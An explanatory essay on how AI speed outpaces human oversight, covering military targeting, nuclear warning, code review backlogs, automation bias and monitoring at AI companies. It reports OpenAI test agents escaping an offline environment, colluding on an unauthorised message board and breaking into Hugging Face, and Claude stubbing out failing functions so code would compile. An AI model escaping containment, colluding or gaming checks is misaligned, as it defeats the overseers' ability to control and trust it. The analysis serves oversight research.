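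The army rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army also said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), that the data was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure may skip an independent examination that the rules require. The sources were anonymous, and the army has not published records of how long its officers spent on each target, so outsiders cannot settle the question. But several officers gave similar accounts, so the report is hard to dismiss as one person's exaggeration.

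Delay can sometimes cost lives too, as defenders of fast targeting say, because a commander who escapes may organise the next attack. This differs from the argument for Phalanx, which has to fire before a missile arrives. According to *+972*, the army often bombed people on Lavender's list at home at night, because they were easier to find there. For many of them, the time pressure came from the number of targets the army wanted to strike each day. The army could have spent an hour reviewing each of them if it had accepted fewer strikes or assigned more reviewers. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. An hour each would take 37,000 hours, which a hundred analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days.

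In March 2026, the Washington Post reported that the US military had struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in February. The military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program from the software company Palantir that included Anthropic's Claude, to help find and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI tools had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds, but that people always made the final decision on what to strike.

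A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them months earlier. Cooper's statement doesn't give the time either. A person can make the final decision in five seconds or five hours, so whether they exercised judgement depends on how long they had, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected a target.

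### Minutes of nuclear warning

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes or less. Satellites detect the launch within about a minute, but officers must then assess the warning, reach the president and explain the options. If the president wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, the order also has to reach the crews in time. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan complained that a president might have six minutes (enough to read about 1,400 words) to respond to a blip on a radar screen and decide whether to unleash Armageddon.

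In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that American leaders already have too little time to respond to a nuclear attack, because faster and stealthier missiles could kill them first. They proposed an automated system that would carry out a response the president had chosen beforehand. The system might deter an attack, because an enemy who knew about it could not expect to avoid retaliation by striking quickly.

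The record of warning systems is strong evidence against this. In November 1979 the American system displayed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into a live computer. Officers compared the warning with raw data from satellites and radars and found within about six minutes that it was false. In September 1983 a new Soviet system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would involve far more than five. Investigators later found that the satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

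Nuclear early-warning systems have produced several serious false alarms since the Cold War began, but they have never detected a nuclear attack because there hasn't been one. So nobody can measure how well software would recognise a real attack, and an alarm is much more likely to be false than true. Petrov also used knowledge that wasn't programmed into the warning system. He reasoned that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles. A program could include that rule once somebody had thought of it, but the next false alarm may look different.

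A person is a weaker safeguard if all her information comes from the same faulty sensors. More time then helps only if she can use it to check the warning another way, as the American officers did in 1979. The United States might lose its land-based missiles by waiting, but it could still retaliate hours or days later from missile submarines, which an attacker would struggle to find. Much of the six-minute deadline therefore comes from plans to launch the land-based missiles early, and a government could lengthen it by giving up that option.

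The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in 2024. None of these commitments guarantees a minimum amount of time to decide.

### Computer attacks that last days

People often describe AI cyberattacks as too fast for defenders to follow. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, known as GTG-1002, that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the campaign used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

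Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. Anthropic first said that the AI made thousands of requests a second at its peak, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several a second. The lower rate is still too fast for a human hacker, though far slower than the 1,500 or so trades a second that Knight Capital's faulty software made in 2012. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as it identified them.

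In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The times below are mostly from OpenAI's August technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents' access is from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

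| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unusual activity in an earlier test, but they don't stop it |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents in a new round of tests reach the internet |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator access, less than 13 hours after the first command |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
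| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

Much of this was slow for machines. The agents took more than three and a half days to get from the internet to running commands at Hugging Face. They carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That is an average of one every 22 seconds, though their pace varied a lot.

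The agents' conversation would have been harder to follow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents for the AI testing organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents on the board posted more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or nine or ten a minute. If each contained only 25 words, a person would have had to read at full speed, day and night, to keep up. But a supervisor didn't need to read them all to see that agents that were supposed to work separately were talking to one another.

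OpenAI had several chances to notice this. The staff who investigated the June alert found that agents were using a software store as a message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded the store, OpenAI took it offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. Unlike the Patriot crew, OpenAI's staff had days to think, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

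Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin shutting down the tests, and meanwhile agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. METR's investigators found that it had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. Hugging Face's defenders were therefore not the only reason the attack ended.

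Finding out who was responsible took longest. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer the same day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), or a day later, according to OpenAI. On 20 July, nine days after the first command, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack.

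It is less clear how quickly Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the attack ended two days after it was detected, which suggests that Hugging Face noticed it on Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

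Hugging Face used AI to find the attack among its security records and then reconstruct it from more than 17,000 logged events. It reported that this took hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own computers. It also changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The agents took more than ten hours after their first command to gain administrator access, so a responder who shut them out after one hour would have done so well before they gained it.

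## When machines produce more than people can check

A supervisor may lose control because there are too many decisions to check, even when none of them is urgent. Nobody has to judge AI-written code or a mathematical proof within seconds, for example. But when a machine produces work faster than people can check it, some of it gets less attention than it needs, whether or not anyone chose that.

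### How a review queue grows

Suppose a programmer can check 40 changes to a program in an eight-hour day, at 12 minutes each, and AI agents send her 60. After t days her backlog is:

B = (λ − μ)t

Here λ is the number of changes that arrive each day and μ is the number she can check properly in a day. Her backlog grows by 20 changes a day. After 20 working days it holds 400, and a new change waits ten days for review. She can prevent this by spending 8 minutes on each change instead of 12, or by accepting 20 a day without looking at them. Otherwise, her employer has to hire more reviewers or slow the agents down.

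Waiting times rise steeply even before the work exceeds her capacity, because changes arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(μ − λ) days. With 30 arrivals a day, that is a tenth of a working day, or 48 minutes. Increasing arrivals by 30%, to 39 a day, makes it ten times as long, a whole working day.

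### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. After 11 days Sumner merged the result into Bun's main codebase, adding 1,009,272 lines.

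A common guideline limits code review to 300 to 500 lines an hour. It comes largely from a 2006 study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells reviewing software. Reviewers who exceeded 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects than average. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,785 hours to read as many lines as the Zig version had, and 3,364 hours to read everything the change added. Reading the added code in 11 days would take about 38 reviewers working eight hours a day. Even at 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it.

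Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side, but relied mainly on automatic checks. Bun's existing test suite makes more than a million checks, and he could run it unchanged on the Rust version because the tests were written in a third language. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also rejects many kinds of memory error. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner had told them to assume the change was wrong.

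When Sumner noticed a recurring fault, he corrected the instructions instead of the code. Once, he asked Claude to make every part of the program compile, and it replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject long-winded excuses for workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

The translated program passed every test on all six types of computer before Sumner merged it. By July he knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One instruction, for example, was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the instruction disappeared too. A person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed this. In July, Willison found the Rust version inside his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code, which supports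 Sumner's claim that it was already in wide use.

Bun was unusually easy to check because the old version defined what the new one should do and the tests already existed. With new software, somebody has to decide what counts as correct, and an agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

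The average developer at the company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median length of a pull request also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
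|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's review queue was overloaded. Changes took longer to go from first draft to merge, and nearly a third were merged without human review. Reviewers also checked less thoroughly. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

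None of this caused an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden decline, but point out that these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may rarely have caught anything serious enough to reverse. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how much the company lost.

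The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using AI. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives a lower estimate of AI's effect, 1.46 times the earlier output. More pull requests also do not necessarily mean more finished software. Reviewers were under pressure either way, because they had to deal with the whole increase.

Evidence from open-source software is similar but harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related projects, in which people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.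 Their work already received less review than other people's in early 2024, so agents explain only part of the difference. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

### Vulnerability reports

People can also use AI to create work that others must check. Many widely used programs depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who must investigate every report of a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data, said in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four of his security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each. About a fifth of that year's reports looked like AI-written nonsense, and only about one in twenty described a real flaw. If three people spent an hour each on every report, the team spent about 60 hours of work for each real flaw. In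 January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

The quality of AI-assisted reports has since improved, but this has not necessarily reduced the work, because maintainers still have to check every report and then fix the bugs that the correct ones identify. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in early 2026 that the number of reports had risen over about two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

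A good report can greatly shorten the time it takes to check a finding. RSA Conference describes two cases from 2026 in which researchers using AI found flaws in unfamiliar programs within a week. Their reports were so precise that the maintainers confirmed the flaws and began fixing them within a day, although the later steps took months. A reviewer's workload therefore depends on how much evidence comes with each item as well as on the number of items. The sender can often supply that evidence with less work than the reviewer would need to reconstruct it.

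### What happens to a reviewer's attention

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, but the queue formula assumes that a reviewer's accuracy stays constant. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

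Reviewers also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A better AI system can therefore make its reviewer less reliable. If the system makes mistakes in 10% of cases and the reviewer misses 16% of them, 1.6% of all cases contain an undetected mistake. If the system improves to 1% and the reviewer then misses 30%, the proportion falls to 0.3%. The better system is still much safer, but the reviewer contributes less to that safety.

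People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed the aid 65% of the time.

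Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's errors. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms after seeing a rating that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group got 82% of cases right when the rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. A 2006 review of computer systems that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so doctors were often right to override them, but doing so gave them practice in dismissing all warnings.

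Data on AI agents are also ambiguous. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. Users may have been careless, or many of the requests may have been harmless. The company also found that experienced users let the agent work without asking in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it worked, and the interruptions suggest that some were still paying attention.

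Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually erodes the skills that supervision needs. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their paper is a position statement that draws on other people's research. The short-term effects on attention are much better established than the long-term loss of skill, for which much of the evidence is still preliminary.

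### Signing off in 1.2 seconds

Organisations were already using human review as a formality before AI agents existed. In March 2023 the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors employed by the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program identified claims for tests and treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

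At 238 words a minute, a person reads fewer than five words in 1.2 seconds. The doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims, whereas five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool without AI, that it sped up payments, and that doctors used it only after patients had received their treatment. That answers the charge that the program prevented treatment, but does not explain what a doctor's signature added. A faster or more intelligent program would not have given doctors more time for each claim, because the company had decided how much of their time to pay for.

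### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name and expects overseers to remain aware of it.

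*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum caseload. Suppose an agent ranks 5,000 applicants and a recruiter has 20 hours to review them. That gives her 14.4 seconds for each, enough to read 57 words. She may understand the system, know about automation bias and have the power to reverse every ranking, but she can't use that power well without reading the applications. Warning people about a bias also doesn't reliably remove it.

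A court could still decide that oversight at this pace isn't "effective", and technical standards could limit workload. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) expected a draft standard on oversight to address agents that take many steps on their own, but noted that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents by early 2026. They list recruitment agents as high-risk and coding agents as generally subject to lighter duties, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to a project like Bun. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly because agents are meant to work largely without people.

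### Sampling and selective approval

People don't need to check everything to learn how good a machine's work is. If a proportion p of its output is faulty, a random sample of n items contains at least one fault with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the output is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a fault, whether the machine produced ten thousand items or ten million. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to measure common faults but almost useless for finding a rare one. If one item in a million contains a hidden way into a bank's computers, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it.

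AI companies combine sampling with automatic monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses figures published by Anthropic to estimate how much of its agents' work people see. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so people read roughly one in every one to two million records.

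Spending two minutes on every flagged record would take 83 full-time reviewers. A large company could hire that many, but many records are far too long to read in two minutes. The 50 records that people read are also not a random sample, because AI systems filter and summarise the flags first. Reviewers can find false alarms in these records but learn little about what the monitors miss. Adding some randomly chosen, unflagged records would help reviewers find those misses.

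A company can also require human approval only for irreversible actions. If these made up 1% of the requests from the agent that asked for approval every ten seconds, careful review of a day's requests would take about one hour instead of 96. The fraction may be hard to keep that low in software, because a change to a program can be undone, but a data leak it causes cannot. Many small reversible changes can also add up to a program that nobody understands well enough to repair.

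### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. If one expert needed a 40-hour week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 14 working years. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it, so readers don't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

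Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read. Nobody has to read them all to check the result, because a false start that isn't in the final proof can't make the proof wrong.

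People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. If a definition accidentally describes numbers that can't exist, Lean will accept any conclusion about them, since there is no counterexample. Experts also have to judge whether a result is new or worth knowing. These tasks usually take much less time than checking the proof, but they need the same scarce experts.

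Outside mathematics, it is often harder to state what counts as correct. Programmers can prove that a sorting program puts names in order, but not that a website is easy to use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that programs can check a lot of software automatically, while legal work needs the judgement of a qualified person. Automatic checking will therefore help reviewers much more in some fields than in others, and some of the worst backlogs may form in professions where only a person can tell whether a plausible answer is good.

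### Who checks the AI reviewers

Of these remedies, only AI reviewers can read everything and grow in capacity as fast as the output. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Giving the reviewer a separate context, as Sumner did, keeps the author's reasoning from influencing it, but the weights are still the same. The mistakes of a model from another developer would probably be more independent of the author's. In either case, people have to find out how well the reviewers work.

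Organisations can test their reviewers by planting faults and counting how many get through. American airport security already does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the X-rays that screeners inspect. Suppose AI reviewers catch 95% of planted faults and pass them to people, who recognise 80% of those. Together they stop 76%, so nearly a quarter get through, even though the AI reviewers miss only 5%. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors in this way, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who check what the monitors flag. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people are more careful when they suspect a test. Planting faults regularly might also make people more attentive, because they would see faults more often.

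Detection is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report their "time-to-review-and-patch", which is the sum of three delays:

T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃

There are three delays between an agent's action and a remedy: the time until the monitor flags the action, the time until a person starts reviewing the flag, and the time from then until the remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly 90% of the total, about 2 hours and 48 minutes, came after the review began. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes, whereas giving the reviewer the authority to pause the run immediately might have saved more than two hours.

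A queue would lengthen the second delay. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to read 50 a week, the last flag would wait almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but they would need to work 100 times as fast to finish within a week. A lengthening delay could therefore warn a company or regulator that reviewers were falling behind before any failure became public.

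A company could shorten the delay without improving oversight, by making its monitors less sensitive or letting AI systems close flags themselves. The measure would also exclude anything the monitors missed. Regulators would need to see it alongside the results of planted-fault tests and a count of the flags that no person had read.

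## Where the rest of the world sets the pace

Human review is only one of the slow steps that remain when a machine speeds up part of an activity. Others include growing cells, moving heavy machinery, and getting people to agree.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. Engineers later turned his argument into a formula:

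S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days of the work 50 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 1.6 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 21.6 days and goes about 4.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave those 20 days, so it couldn't make the project more than 5 times faster. A better machine could save at most another 1.6 days, whereas halving the slow part would save 10.

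The law describes how long a single project takes. A company may still finish more projects in the same time by running ten of them side by side, unless they all need the same laboratory or expert. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with a faster computer usually take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A chemist might use AI to examine a million possible drugs instead of a thousand. She would probably find a better one, but testing it on patients would take as long as before.

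### Steps that are hard to hurry

The American company Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened those 342 days by less than 1%.

Much of the remaining time was spent waiting for evidence. About 30,000 volunteers joined Moderna's final trial, and the researchers had to wait until enough of them caught Covid-19. Twice as many volunteers would have produced cases about twice as fast. But regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data on half the participants after their last dose, and adding volunteers could not have shortened that wait.

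Even so, most vaccines take many years, and this one took 11 months. Governments paid for factories before the results were known, and companies overlapped stages they normally do one after another. So when delay comes from money and procedure rather than biology, people can remove a lot of it without AI.

Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, so growing a million from one takes about 20 days (2²⁰ is roughly a million). A researcher can start a thousand dishes at once, but five such experiments take 100 days if each depends on the result of the last.

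Large machines are slow for a different reason. Sandberg estimates how long a controller waits between sending a command and detecting the response. In seconds, his estimate is:

t = (2/v + K)L

where L is the size of the moving part, v is the speed of the signal and K is the part's sluggishness. A signal crosses a metre of cable and returns in about ten billionths of a second, so K accounts for nearly all of the wait. If a 10-centimetre arm takes 0.05 seconds to respond, a one-metre arm of the same kind takes about 0.5. A 1-gigahertz processor ticks 500 million times in that half-second.

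Signals take a noticeable time to travel long distances. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 70% of its speed in a vacuum, so a message from London to New York and back takes at least 53 milliseconds. Trading firms have built chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. The towers cut the round trip from about 13 milliseconds to 8.5, and the speed of light rules out anything below about 8.

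A fast machine can also have too little evidence to work with. Suppose a camera collects 10,000 particles of light in each picture. The number varies at random by about √10,000, or 100, which is an error of 1%. If the camera takes pictures a thousand times as often, each one collects 10 particles and the error rises to about 32%. Sandberg expects that as computers get faster, decisions will be delayed more often by missing information than by calculation. How soon someone can decide then depends on how much uncertainty they will accept.

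People impose other delays on purpose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article on AI's role in AI research, points out that more intelligence can't bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. American government agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. AI could draft the rule and summarise the comments in minutes, but people would still need the comment period to learn about the rule and object to it.

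These delays also give supervisors time to intervene. However quickly AI designs a drug, a regulator with doubts can stop it at any point during years of trials.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepted most of these limits in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He rejected the idea that such AI would transform the world within days. He wrote that experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, that some data don't exist yet, and that laws and habits hold back technologies that already work, such as nuclear power.

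He still predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the steps that AI can't speed up take no more than a tenth of today's research time. If they took a fifth, progress could be at most five times faster.

Amodei was optimistic because he thought AI could change the slow steps as well as the fast ones. He expected better measurements and simulations to reduce the number of experiments needed, and better drugs to need shorter trials. More effective drugs do allow smaller trials, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to demonstrate it. But a trial to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years will take at least five years, however well the drug works. Amodei expected AI to find ways around many such obstacles over time,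 which is plausible in some cases but unproven in most.

Nobody can test the forecast yet, because the ten years it covers begin only when AI of that kind exists. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of general ability, on its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Amodei later suggested, in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", that AI might be only one or two years away from building its own successors without help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development.

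### From writing code to releasing it

Software is a good place to measure bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and online records show each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about equally active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

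The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
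| Projects | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. With that elasticity, unlimited code would multiply the output of the next stage by:

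(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which that output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.8, twice as much code raises output by 49%, and an infinite amount raises it by only 71%. Amdahl's law would allow a fivefold gain with p = 0.8, because a developer who saves time on coding could spend it on the slow steps. The 71% assumes that people do the same amount of work at the later stage as before, so it is probably too pessimistic for the long run.

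The count of releases may also understate the gain, because one release can contain more improvements than it used to. But although new apps became more common in most of the four online stores the researchers examined, total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor or people need longer to find the good ones, and the researchers can't tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

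### The pace of research at Anthropic

An AI company's own staff are among the people most likely to gain from AI. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

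Overall progress has sped up much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Code review had become a bottleneck by June, and staff had far more ideas than they could pursue. Experiments also need computing power, which researchers don't gain by working faster.

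Estimates differ on how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling would take roughly ten times the observed gain, or about a 40-fold speed-up. Redwood Research's own guess is that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. By Amdahl's law, Anthropic's figure implies that staff work accounts for about 51% of the time that progress takes, and Redwood Research's implies about 63%. If staff really worked four times as fast, the overall pace would be 1.6 times as fast on the first figure and 1.9 times on the second, so both are consistent with the finding that the pace had not doubled. With a tenfold speed-up, the pace would be 1.9 or 2.3 times as fast. The law is only a rough model of a company, because staff and computers work at the same time rather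 than in turn.

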